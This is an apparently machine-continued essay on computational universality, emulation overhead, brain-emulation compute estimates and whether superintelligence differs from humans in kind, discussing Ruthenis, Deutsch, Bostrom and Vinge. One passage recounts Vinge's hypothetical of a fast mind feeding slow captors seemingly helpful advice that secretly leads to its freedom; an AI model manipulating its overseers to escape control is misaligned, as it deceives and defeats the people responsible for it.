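In 1936 Turing showed that a single machine could do the work of every other computing machine. These machines read and write symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a table of rules. In *The Myth of the Turing Machine* (2002), the philosopher Chris Eliasmith gives the table for a machine that adds. It represents 2 + 3 as 110111, with a zero separating the two numbers. The machine moves right until it reaches the zero, changes it to a one, erases a one at the far end and moves back, which leaves 11111. The table has eight rules, and this sum takes 14 steps.

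Anybody could follow the eight rules without knowing what addition is. A universal machine works the same way. It takes another machine's table of rules as part of its input and follows them. For each step of the original machine, it reads the square, finds the right rule, carries it out and notes which rules apply next. If each of those counts as one operation, the sum takes 56 operations instead of 14, a fourfold overhead.

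Very simple systems can be universal. In Rule 110, a row of black and white squares changes step by step, and each square's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that a long enough row with the right starting pattern can carry out any computation that a supercomputer can. Nobody would call a row of squares intelligent, so universality can't explain why one mind is smarter than another.

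The overhead of emulation can grow with the size of the system being emulated. With general methods, the work of emulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one roughly doubles with each extra quantum bit, so an ordinary computer a million times faster could emulate only about 20 more bits. Few neuroscientists think brains are quantum computers, so the overhead of emulating a brain probably doesn't grow this fast.

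### Ruthenis on people and octopuses

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, applies the idea of universality to people. Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, as with universality, and that people have it because they can imagine and model any mathematical object. If everything in the world has a mathematical description, people can in principle understand everything. Some things are too complicated to keep in one's head, but pen and paper help, and Ruthenis considers the remaining limits merely quantitative.

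A commenter asked what the world would look like if there were no such threshold. Ruthenis answered that we would see animals such as octopuses carry out long, successful sequences of actions and have no idea why they worked. Instead, Ruthenis says, people can always figure out what an animal is trying to do, what evidence it is using and why its plan succeeds. Ruthenis concludes that humans can model any animal's cognition, though some animals may have specialised methods better than ours.

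One commenter objected that animals did baffle people at first. People kept bees for thousands of years before Karl von Frisch worked out, in the 1940s, that a returning bee's dance tells the others where to find food, and he had a scientific tradition and its instruments to help him. The commenter thinks people understand animals mainly because language lets them pool observations over generations, and that no single mental threshold is needed to explain it. Ruthenis replied that language and culture are only possible for a mind already past the threshold.

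Another commenter pointed out that people could be smarter than octopuses without being near a ceiling. This is a good objection, because if intelligence were a single scale with no threshold, and people were well above octopuses on it, people would still understand octopuses. It wouldn't follow that they could understand everything else.

A third objection is that the threshold for universality is so low that artificial neural networks may have crossed it by 1995. Ruthenis agreed that universality isn't enough, and said a mind also needs a way to plan with ideas it has only just acquired. For example, someone who had forgotten noughts and crosses could hear the rules, think for an hour and easily beat an opponent who moved at random, without any practice games. The commenter answered that computer scientists have combined universal machines with planning methods for decades without a sudden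 leap in ability. In their view, most progress has come from accumulating better knowledge and techniques to run on such machines.

Even if Ruthenis is right about all this, understanding a mind isn't the same as matching it. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second and then covered them with white squares. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu was much better than university students at touching the squares in numerical order. The students understood exactly what Ayumu was doing, but that didn't help them do it. (Other researchers later found that people could match Ayumu after a lot of practice.)

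Ruthenis doesn't claim that people beat animals at every task, and accepts that minds with general intelligence can differ in working memory and computing power. But the reply to the critics needs a claim about performance, because they object that one system can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others.

### When emulation guarantees dominance

Emulation guarantees that system A can match system B's performance if A meets three conditions. A must be able to emulate B with an overhead of at most a factor of k, whatever B is doing. It must also have enough memory for everything B stores and perform at least k times as many steps per second as B.

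As with the games console, an emulator keeps up with the original if its speed advantage is at least as large as its overhead. A meets that condition on every task, so it gets B's answer at least as soon as B does, and therefore dominates B.

This result doesn't depend on how A is organised. An unusual architecture can give B an advantage, but if the overhead is limited, a fast enough A will overcome it. Kelly's objection that a single scale makes no sense doesn't apply to such a pair.

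Two imaginary processors illustrate how fast one processor may have to run to match another. Processor B runs at 3 GHz and does any operation in one cycle, while processor A needs 20 cycles for a floating-point operation. The table shows how long A would take to do 12 billion operations of each kind at different clock speeds. B takes 4 seconds for each kind.

| A's clock speed | Integer work | Floating-point work | Result |
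|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GHz | 6 seconds | 120 seconds | B dominates A |
| 4 GHz | 3 seconds | 60 seconds | Neither dominates |
| 40 GHz | 0.3 seconds | 6 seconds | Neither dominates |
| 60 GHz | 0.2 seconds | 4 seconds | A dominates B |

A is faster than B at floating-point work only when A runs above 60 GHz, 20 times B's clock speed. When A runs at 3 GHz or less, B is at least as good at every task and better at some. Between 3 and 60 GHz, which includes every processor anyone is likely to build soon, neither is better at everything.

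If A emulates B with an overhead of k and B emulates A with an overhead of j, emulation ranks the two only if A is at least k times as fast as B or B is at least j times as fast as A. If both overheads are 50, emulation doesn't determine which is better when A's speed is between one-fiftieth of B's and 50 times B's. Emulation therefore ranks some systems above others but leaves many pairs unordered.

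In practice, A also has to know when emulating B would work better than its own method. It could run both, switching between them at every step, but then it would need to be 2k times as fast as B and would still have to recognise the better answer. That is easy if the answer is a mathematical proof, which A can check, but harder if it is business advice. A system that is good at judging business advice might not need B's help.

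### Running a chess engine by hand

In principle, a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, including emulating a chess engine. Suppose the engine needs a billion instructions to choose a move, which takes a modern processor less than a second. A person carrying out one instruction per second would need about 32 years without stopping, or 95 years at eight hours a day. One error in every million instructions would mean a thousand errors per move, any of which could change the result.

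A person who carried out a chess engine's computations by hand without mistakes would play exactly as the engine does, even if they didn't know how a knight moves. They would beat the world champion if they had enough time, though the game might take longer than a lifetime. But nobody would say that this person plays chess as well as the engine, because chess games are timed. Ruthenis is right that the limit is only quantitative, but the person would still be too slow to win a timed game.

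Foresight Institute's *intelligence and the chinese room* describes the same problem for a whole mind. If AI programs are possible, anyone who can follow a program with paper and pencil is, in one sense, as powerful as any possible intelligence. But the essay's guess is that working by hand would be a quadrillion times slower, so one second of the program's thinking would take about 32 million years.

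According to the essay, there must be a limit to how much a better program can make up for such slowness. Otherwise, a person shuffling cards could run a program good enough to hold a conversation at normal speed. Some tasks take a minimum number of steps. For example, finding the largest of a million unsorted numbers requires looking at all of them, which takes more than eleven days at one per second.

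Eliasmith gives the example of two machines that can both work out whether an approaching object is friend or foe, one in less than a second and the other in nearly ten minutes. If the object is an enemy, the slower machine may be destroyed before it finishes. Similarly, a machine that goes through all the right steps for catching a baseball, but too slowly, misses it.

He thinks the mistake comes from the phrase "computational system", which can refer either to a set of calculations or to a physical thing that performs them. The theory of universal machines is about the calculations, whereas minds are physical things that compute at some speed. The first step of the emulation argument has the same ambiguity, because "a mind is a computation" leaves out the time the mind takes.

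Part of Eliasmith's case is weaker because it relies on a theorem by Andrei Kolmogorov about computers that run each other's programs. The theorem concerns the length of programs, not their running time. An emulator adds its own length only once, however long the program is, but it adds running time at every step. Eliasmith's conclusion that time matters doesn't need the theorem.

Emulation isn't always too slow, though. A laptop can emulate an old games console faster than the console itself ran. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly correctly points out that real computers don't have unlimited time or memory. But he goes too far when he claims that equivalent thinking requires equivalent physical material, so that very human-like thought needs something very like human brain tissue. That would follow only if the overhead of emulation were too large for any available computer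 to make up for, and nobody can tell whether it is without estimating the overhead.

### How much computing power a brain needs

Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain vary widely. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, carry about 10^16 signals per second, and that each signal takes about 1,000 calculations to emulate, for a total of 10^19 calculations per second. But he thought 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to do the same jobs as every brain region without copying the details.

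Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that emulating a mouse brain would take about 10^14 calculations per second, or 0.3 to 4 million for each nerve cell. At the same rate per cell, a human brain with 86 billion nerve cells would need roughly 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated that doing tasks as well as a human brain would take 10^13 to 10^17 calculations per second, based on what nerve cells and synapses do. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated that simulating a brain down to single molecules would take about 10^43.

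The largest supercomputers perform more than 10^18 calculations per second. The table shows how long a machine performing exactly 10^18 calculations per second would take to emulate one second of human thought.

| Estimate | Calculations per second | Time to emulate one second |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 0.00001 seconds |
| Kurzweil, same jobs | 10^16 | 0.01 seconds |
| Mouse figures scaled up | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 0.03 to 0.3 seconds |
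| Kurzweil, full emulation | 10^19 | 10 seconds |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^17 years |

If the lowest of these estimates is right, the machine could do a person's thinking 100,000 times faster than the person, which is a hundred times faster than Aaronson's imaginary Einstein. If the highest is right, Kelly is correct in practice, at least about exact copies. Most of the uncertainty is about how much detail an emulation needs. Simulating individual atoms would take so much computation that Zanichelli and colleagues think it unrealistic even for one nerve cell over a useful length of time.

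Speed is only one of the conditions for dominance. Zanichelli and colleagues note that one of NVIDIA's best chips can do the calculations for a mouse brain quickly enough, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, and the emulation needs 1,000 to 2,000. Four to seven chips would have enough memory, but they would have to exchange signals quickly enough to keep up. Emulating a human brain with the same amount of memory per nerve cell would need the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 chips. Large AI data centres have many more chips than that.

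The overhead also depends on the hardware. Researchers often test their machines on a model of a small patch of cortex with about 77,000 nerve cells and 300 million synapses. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports that a system called neuroAIx runs the model 20 times faster than real tissue. SpiNNaker, a computer built for simulating nerve cells, at first ran it 20 times slower than real tissue. Its engineers had designed it to update the cells every millisecond, but this model needs ten updates per millisecond. SpiNNaker later ran the model in real time, after researchers rearranged the work to suit it.

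### When the program or the senses are missing

*CerebroSim* (2026) describes a brain simulator that can handle 100 trillion synapses, roughly as many as a human brain has. But a simulator can't emulate a particular person without data on how that person's brain is connected and how strong each connection is.

People can't yet emulate even a worm. *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 nerve cells, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models reproduce particular behaviours but not the whole animal, and that researchers have recorded only about half of its nerve cells at once. The diagram shows which cells connect but not everything about how they affect each other, and working out function from structure is still an unsolved problem. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this much detail is about a cubic millimetre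 and contains around 16,000 nerve cells, of which researchers have fully checked 104.

People are smarter than worms by any ordinary standard, and they have computers fast enough to simulate the worm's 302 nerve cells, but they don't have the worm's program. So universality alone doesn't establish the third step of the argument, that a smarter system can carry out a less intelligent mind's computation.

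In theory, a system could get round this by trying every program. Marcus Hutter, who helped devise the universal intelligence formula, describes such a system in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It runs every program up to a certain length and time limit, and uses the best output. If the other mind's program is within those limits, the system does at least as well as that mind, without anyone having to identify the program.

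The computation time is roughly the time limit multiplied by 2 to the power of the program's length in bits. For a program of only 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, that means a factor of around 10^30. The system must also avoid choosing a program that overrates its own answers. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* therefore admits only programs with a proof that they don't overrate their answers, and the time needed to search for these proofs also grows exponentially with their length. Hutter has proved something very close to the fifth step of the emulation argument, but no real system could apply the method to a mind of any significant complexity.

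AI systems are much easier to emulate than animals. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough memory can run an exact copy. An AI agent with access to a computer can do the same, or download a chess engine and run it at full speed. The emulation argument therefore works best for comparing machines whose programs are available.

A missing sense is another obstacle. A bloodhound can follow a person's trail through a wood by smell. A computer running a perfect emulation of the dog's brain couldn't follow the trail without something like the dog's nose and legs. The dominance result covers only tasks where both systems receive the same information and can act on their conclusions.

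### Imitating a mind without emulating it

A language model can write convincingly like a nervous ten-year-old or a bad poet because it has learned what such people write. This isn't the same as emulating a less intelligent mind. The model doesn't have a copy of any particular child's mind, so it has no way to work out which sums that child would get wrong.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model trained on somebody's diary. It might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or say that it didn't. A diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that produced it.

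The reply to the critics needs emulation only for tasks at which the supposedly less intelligent mind is better, such as Ayumu's memory for numerals, because a system gains nothing by emulating a mind it already outperforms. Imitation fails at these tasks. Writing a convincing description of how Ayumu remembers numerals, for example, wouldn't help a system remember them. Similarly, a language model can imitate a grandmaster's commentary more easily than a grandmaster's moves.

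### Building the missing part

A system may be able to catch up without emulating anything. The reading-group participant who compared people to chips from one series suggested that an AI with superhuman engineering skill but poor arithmetic would design a coprocessor, an extra chip to do the arithmetic. Engineers already do something similar with FPGAs, chips whose circuits they can rearrange after manufacture. The participant said that programming FPGAs is very complicated but can bring enormous gains in speed. Once one AI had worked out a design, others could copy and improve it. The neuroAIx system, which runs the patch of cortex 20 times faster than real tissue, is built from FPGAs.

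Adding a new part is often better than emulation, as processor A shows. Without a floating-point unit, A needs a clock speed of at least 60 GHz to dominate B. A unit that does each operation in one cycle cuts the overhead from 20 to 1, so A then dominates B at 3 GHz or more. At its normal 4 GHz, A is a third faster than B at everything.

Building a part takes time, so it saves time overall only if the system will use the part often enough. A takes 60 seconds to do the 12 billion floating-point operations by itself and would take 3 seconds with the new unit, a saving of 57 seconds. If designing and installing the unit took 1,000 hours, A would have to repeat the task about 63,000 times to recover that time. A copy of A that received the finished design would save time almost from the start. But neither designing a part nor installing one from a finished design would have helped the machine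 in Eliasmith's example, which had to identify the approaching object immediately.

People have relied on this strategy more than on anything like emulation. Nobody has copied the part of a squirrel's brain that remembers where it hid its acorns, but someone with a notebook and a GPS device could record the locations of several thousand acorns more accurately than the squirrel can. People also wrote the chess engine that would take a person 32 years to run by hand.

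Without a notebook, a person can't match a squirrel at finding acorns, so the advantage belongs to the person and the notebook together. Whether the notebook counts as part of the person's intelligence is partly a question of definition. It makes sense to count it when predicting what people will be able to do to squirrels, because people can nearly always get a notebook.

This reply also depends on engineering skill. A system with brilliant social skills but no engineering skill might never build its missing coprocessor, unless it could persuade someone else to. Designing new components is similar to designing AI, the skill in Good's argument, so the reply supports the idea that this skill matters more than others. The reply doesn't show that systems good at engineering can build every missing part. For some abilities, such as judging which research ideas are worth pursuing, nobody yet knows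 what the part would look like. If two rivals can both build what they lack, which one ends up ahead depends on how quickly each can do it.

### What "smarter" means in the argument

The third step of the argument uses the word "smarter", and the critics doubted that this word has a clear meaning, so its possible meanings are worth trying out one at a time.

If "smarter" means "able to do at least as well at everything", the conclusion is true by definition, and emulation adds nothing to the argument. The critics would reply that in many pairs of minds, neither is smarter in this sense, and the argument gives them no reason to think otherwise.

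If "smarter" means "universal", we can't use the argument to rank universal systems by intelligence, since they can all emulate each other. By this standard, a 1980s home computer with an unlimited supply of disks is as smart as a data centre, because it could run a modern language model. If the model needed a trillion operations per word and the computer performed a million per second, the computer would produce a word about every 12 days.

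"Smarter" could also mean "having a higher average score across many abilities". The third step is then false, because a system can have a higher average without having the other mind's program or the speed to run it. Processor A at 4 GHz has a higher average than B if integer work is weighted heavily enough, but it is still fifteen times slower than B at floating-point work.

The argument is sound, and not merely true by definition, if "smarter" means "having the other mind's program, enough memory for it, and enough speed to cover the overhead". These are facts about possessions and hardware. Someone who bought a powerful computer and a copy of a chess engine would be smarter than the engine by this definition, even if they knew almost nothing about chess. The purchase would make them harder to beat at chess, but it would be odd to say that it had made them more intelligent.

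In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter aims for a system "more intelligent" than any other with the same limits. He says this requires an order relation for intelligence, a rule for deciding which of two systems has more, and he defines one based on expected reward before proving anything about the system. Anyone who defends a single scale by appealing to emulation also has to supply such a rule, because universality doesn't provide one.

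## Whether minds differ only in speed and memory

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would have any insight worthy of a person after a thousand years of a dog's life. He clearly expected the answer to be no. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in about nine hours. It would know every smell in its simulated world, but it probably wouldn't have begun to learn arithmetic.

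Kelly and other critics of the single scale objected that minds with different designs are good at different things. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed suggests that intelligence might also be unlike clock speed because thinking better may not be the same as thinking faster.

Vinge used the dog to separate two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a person's but faster. "Strong superhumanity" is something more, which he found hard to describe. Even the weak kind could be dangerous. He imagined captors who keep someone locked in a house and think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Within a few years, which the captors would experience as a minute or two, the prisoner could come up with advice that seemed helpful to them and happened to lead to freedom.

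### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom makes a similar distinction in *Superintelligence*, but with three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same online reading group that compared people to chips from one series, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Aaronson's sped-up Einstein is an example.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or individual.
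- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

The first two are easy to compare. Suppose three jobs would each take one ordinary person 100 hours, and people lose no time coordinating.

| Job | One person thinking ten times faster | Ten ordinary people |
|---|---|---|
| Checking receipts, which people can share out | 10 hours | 10 hours |
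| Planning an event, where 40 hours of the work must happen in order | 10 hours | 46 hours |
| Working through a proof, where each step needs the one before | 10 hours | 100 hours |

The reading group's notes conclude that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. A group might still do better at some things because its members know different things and approach problems differently, though a fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

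Having more minds may also help less than it seems. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times as many people as Earth. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there. One member of the reading group doubted that they would produce nearly 700,000 times as much great science. By that reader's count, important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists grew. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The first prize-winning experiments needed a sheet of graphene and a few wires, but a few years later a publishable experiment required stacking several perfectly clean layers and then destroying the surface underneath.

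Quality is harder to describe and, according to the notes, nobody knows what it would mean to multiply it by ten. Bostrom explains it by comparing people with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more computing power in their brains than people do, but they can't make long-term plans as people can. He infers that particular features of the human brain matter as well as its size. He also mentions people with amusia, who can't recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal. If music depends on special circuits that some people lack, there may be other useful talents that everybody lacks.

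Searching a list shows how quality can differ from speed. Two clerks have to find a name in an alphabetical list of a billion. One reads down from the top, which can take a billion looks. The other looks at the middle name, keeps the half that should contain the target, and repeats, which takes at most 30 looks. The first clerk might have to work 33 million times as fast to keep up. With a trillion names, the second clerk needs at most 40 looks, and the first might have to work 25 billion times as fast. No fixed speed advantage would let the first clerk keep up on lists of every length.

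But anyone could teach the first clerk the better method in a minute, whereas nobody has taught it to a dog. If people differed from a superintelligence only in the way the clerks differ from each other, people could catch up by learning.

Bostrom thinks that any of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. He distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do with its present abilities, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after developing new ones. In his view, the three forms have the same indirect reach, and people share it too if we can eventually create any kind of superintelligence. This is a weak kind of equality, though, because creating a mind with an ability doesn't give its creator that ability, just as raising a brain surgeon doesn't teach the parents to operate on brains.

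### Deutsch's case that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, denies that there could be a quality superintelligence. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he considers the worry that AGIs might think so well that people would be to them as insects are to us. He calls this a fallacy because, he argues, human brains can think anything that an AGI can, subject only to limits of speed and memory.

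His argument is partly about hardware and partly about software. The hardware part has four steps:

1. A general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object as closely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory.
2. The human brain is itself a universal computer, so the only limits on the programs it can run are speed and memory.
3. Technology can add speed and memory. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
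4. No other mind can therefore have thoughts that our hardware puts permanently out of our reach.

*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes Deutsch as saying that the first step remained a guess until he proved it in the 1980s, using the quantum theory of computation. The result implies that a computer could emulate a brain, but it doesn't imply the second step, that a brain could emulate any computer. The evidence for the second step is the everyday observation that people can follow the rules of a universal machine with pencil and paper.

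In an interview, Deutsch answered the objection that an alien could have special hardware for an emotion or a kind of insight that people lack. He imagined a person born without the part of the brain that produces love. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that worked out the right signals and adjusted the chemicals would do the same job, and the person could then fall in love.

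The software part concerns ideas, because a brain that could run any program would still need its owner or someone else to come up with the right one. Deutsch thinks people can always do this because they are "universal explainers", able to create explanations of anything that has one. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise their guesses. If all thinking works like this, an AGI must think as we do and can differ from us only in speed, memory and what it has learned.

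Deutsch uses "AGI" to mean a program that can create new explanations, so he thinks a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he wrote that apes learn useful behaviours from each other without understanding what the behaviours are for. Because humans have the ability and apes don't, he thinks the instructions for it must lie in the fairly small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He finds it plausible that one very good idea would be enough to build an AGI.

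Deutsch also does not regard a chess engine as a partial AGI. Programmers improved chess engines by making them focus ever more narrowly on moves likely to win, whereas an AGI could get bored and invent a different game. In remarks reported in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is mainly about choosing one's motivations, not turning them into actions. By that standard, a system that does everything its users ask and never wants anything else is not an AGI, however well it performs.

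Deutsch argues from universality that no mind can be smarter than ours in kind. The emulation argument starts from the same fact and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a smarter system can match a less intelligent one. Deutsch's inference is the more natural one, because emulation works in both directions. If an AGI can run a copy of a person's mind, a person with enough time and paper can run the AGI's program. Whether one system is guaranteed to dominate another depends on how their speed and memory compare with the overhead of emulation, and Deutsch thinks that people can make up any shortfall in either.

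### Can people add speed and memory?

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's view to the claim that all universal computers are equally capable, and adds that no physical machine is universal in the ideal sense.

Deutsch accepts the point about finite machines. He told his interviewer that some travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take a person longer than the age of the universe to solve. He also said no computer could simulate the whole universe, because it would run out of memory and time. But he thinks it is essential to distinguish these limits from limits on what a mind could compute in principle.

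The objection is stronger against his third step, because memory can't be added to a brain as easily as to a laptop. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that human thinking is limited mainly by how fast the brain can make sense of information, not by how fast information gets in. Each brain also stores ideas in its own way, so an implant can't simply load them. If a brain could learn to read signals from an implant, he suggests, it could get the same information through the eyes without surgery.

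Speeding up a brain is probably even harder. People would most likely have to move their minds onto computers, which requires brain emulation that researchers can't yet do for a worm. AI systems already run on computers, so they could benefit from faster chips much sooner than we could. Even if Deutsch is right about what technology can eventually equalise, people might think much more slowly than AI systems for a long time, like the captors Vinge describes.

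Large differences in speed can also amount to differences in kind, because a mind a million times faster than others can finish tasks that would take them more than a lifetime.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* adds that a person with enough extra hardware would be a different kind of mind. Deutsch could reply that the person would still think the same way, just as somebody who learns to write is still the same person. But this reply works only if the person needs only extra speed and memory, which depends on Deutsch's claim about software.

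### Running a program without understanding it

A person can emulate a chess engine by hand without knowing how a knight moves. Likewise, a person who worked through an AGI's program by hand might write down a brilliant theory without understanding any of it.

Deutsch's defenders say that this misses the point, because his claim is about explanation, not following rules. One of them, the LessWrong commenter alanf, argues that if people ever learn to write AGIs, speed and memory won't limit our understanding, so any limit would have to come from something else, and asks what that would be.

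Deutsch's defenders are right that he doesn't confuse running a program with understanding it. But this distinction means that his hardware argument proves less than it seems to. The universality of computers doesn't settle whether there could be a better kind of software than ours, since a brain and a laptop may both be universal and still behave very differently.

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch replies that this amounts to saying the world can't be explained, and compares it to an appeal to the supernatural. That doesn't seem to follow, because Rees could believe that everything has an explanation but that some explanations are too hard for people, just as atoms are natural even though chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory.

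Deutsch's other reply is better. He says that anyone who claims something is impossible should explain why. Mathematicians have proved that some questions are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer them in every case, but nobody has a comparable proof that there are ideas people can't understand. Nobody has proved that there are no such ideas either, and we can't learn much from experience, because a mind can't list the thoughts it is unable to have.

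Working memory may be one limit on human thought, since people can hold only about four or five items in it at a time. Notes help, but a person can look at only part of them at once. Bostrom suspects that some problems have so many connected parts that nobody can solve them piece by piece and check each piece separately. Another possible limit is that evolution fixed some of our habits of thought, which we can't erase and replace with better ones.

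The four-colour theorem hints at what such a limit might feel like. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Most mathematicians came to accept the result, but many complained that the proof didn't explain why it was true. Somebody may yet find a short explanation, as Deutsch would expect, or the long list of cases may be the explanation and be too big for a person to hold in mind.

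Yampolskiy, in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, argues that humans are not general intelligences, and that researchers therefore shouldn't treat "human-level AI" and "AGI" as the same thing. He takes an AGI to be a machine that can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition is similar to Legg and Hutter's and quite different from Deutsch's, so he and Deutsch could disagree about whether people have general intelligence without disagreeing about what people can do.

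In *Superintelligence*, an essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) suggests that qualitative advantages might matter more than processing power and memory. Deutsch can accept this about the gap between apes and people. He denies only that there is another qualitative gap above us.

### Patel's question about literacy

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a more practical objection with Deutsch in the interview *David Deutsch*. He cited a survey in which 21–24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, and described them as unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether people who can't do that could really explain quantum computing.

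Deutsch said they could. If the figure is about 24%, he thinks the cause can't be brain damage or any other hardware fault, so it must be software, meaning the person's ideas, interests and culture. His friend Brett Hall often says he would like to speak Mandarin, but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to move to a foreign country and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. He thinks people who struggle with forms are in a similar position, although some would have to learn a whole way of thinking as well as a skill.

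The survey is weaker evidence than Patel made it sound. It dates from 1992, and many people at the lowest level could add up a deposit slip, though others couldn't. About a quarter of that lowest group were immigrants, many of whom may still have been learning English. Those people fit Deutsch's explanation well.

Patel's next argument was harder to answer. If illiteracy were a choice, it would be strange for the same people also to choose worse-paid jobs and lower IQ scores. He added that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, nearly as closely as the same people's scores on two different days.

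Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and researchers can't control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might respond to some aspect of appearance that identical twins share. Patel pointed out that this requires a trait that researchers have never identified but that parents in different families reliably respond to. This is possible, but there is no evidence for it, and the simpler explanation is that genes affect how well people do on the tests.

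Deutsch didn't need to resist the idea that people are born with faster or slower brains so strongly. He could accept it and still say that everyone can eventually understand everything, just as two laptops can differ in speed and memory and both be universal computers. He also said that software can be genetic, meaning that it is there from the start but can still change, so even the twin studies don't show that the differences lie in hardware.

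Patel's examples weaken the reassurance people might take from Deutsch's view more than they weaken the view itself. Deutsch counts both someone who can't fill in a form and someone who invented quantum computing as universal explainers. So we can infer very little about how far an AGI could surpass us from the fact that it would be one too.

### The dog, the ape and the patient reader

The participants in this dispute largely agree about Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed. Vinge and Bostrom think extra speed doesn't improve the quality of a mind. Deutsch describes a dog caught in a bush, which shakes itself because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse to get free. Running the dog faster would only make it shake faster. The participants' disagreement is about whether anything could be as far above us as we are above dogs, and the example doesn't settle that.

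Vinge's test also gives an odd result when applied to people. Deutsch believes that for hundreds of thousands of years our ancestors could create explanations but invented almost nothing, because their cultures suppressed new ideas in children. A thousand years of Stone Age life would usually have produced very little insight either. If he is right, a mind's achievements over a long period may be better evidence of what it has learned to value than of what kind of mind it is.

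Vinge added that a dog might be different if somebody cleverly rewired its mind before speeding it up. Patel and Deutsch discussed a similar case. Deutsch thinks the program of a human mind could be transferred into an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons. An ape has much less memory, but he guesses that this wouldn't matter much, because people use only part of what they know at any time. For instance, he wasn't using his knowledge of the piano during the interview. He also thinks the experiment would be deeply immoral, since it would create a person with inadequate hardware.

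He may be too optimistic about memory. Knowledge takes up space even when it isn't being used, so an ape with a third of a human's brain tissue might not have room for playing the piano, driving and many other skills. But a human mind may not need all of its usual brain tissue. Some children grow up able to speak and read after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the brain to stop severe epilepsy, though many have lasting difficulties.

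The ape example is also awkward for Deutsch's argument, because he accepts that an ape's brain could run a better kind of program than its current one. So a brain can be universal and still have a mind inferior in kind to another it could run. The same might be true of ours. Bostrom would say that a human brain with some new set of circuits could be as far beyond an ordinary person as the altered ape would be beyond its parents. Deutsch would answer that explanation is the last such step, because a better program could add only speed to a mind that can already explain anything. He may be right, but the ape example doesn't establish this.

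The last case is a person with an IQ of 85 who has unlimited time and paper. Bostrom grants that this person could learn to follow the rules of a universal machine, and so could eventually compute anything a superintelligence could. But he doubts that they would ever discover general relativity alone. Deutsch would expect them to be capable of discovering it, as long as they were interested enough to keep guessing and criticising their guesses.

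Paper helps most when a person understands each page and only needs help remembering it. Suppose an AGI wrote an explanation ten billion words long, and no shorter one was possible. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 230 years to finish it. Even with unlimited time, the reader would forget the early chapters long before the end and have to rely on summaries. Good summaries would be enough if the explanation divided neatly into parts, as most textbooks do. But if every chapter depended on the details of all the others, the reader might check and agree with every step and still not understand why the conclusion was true.
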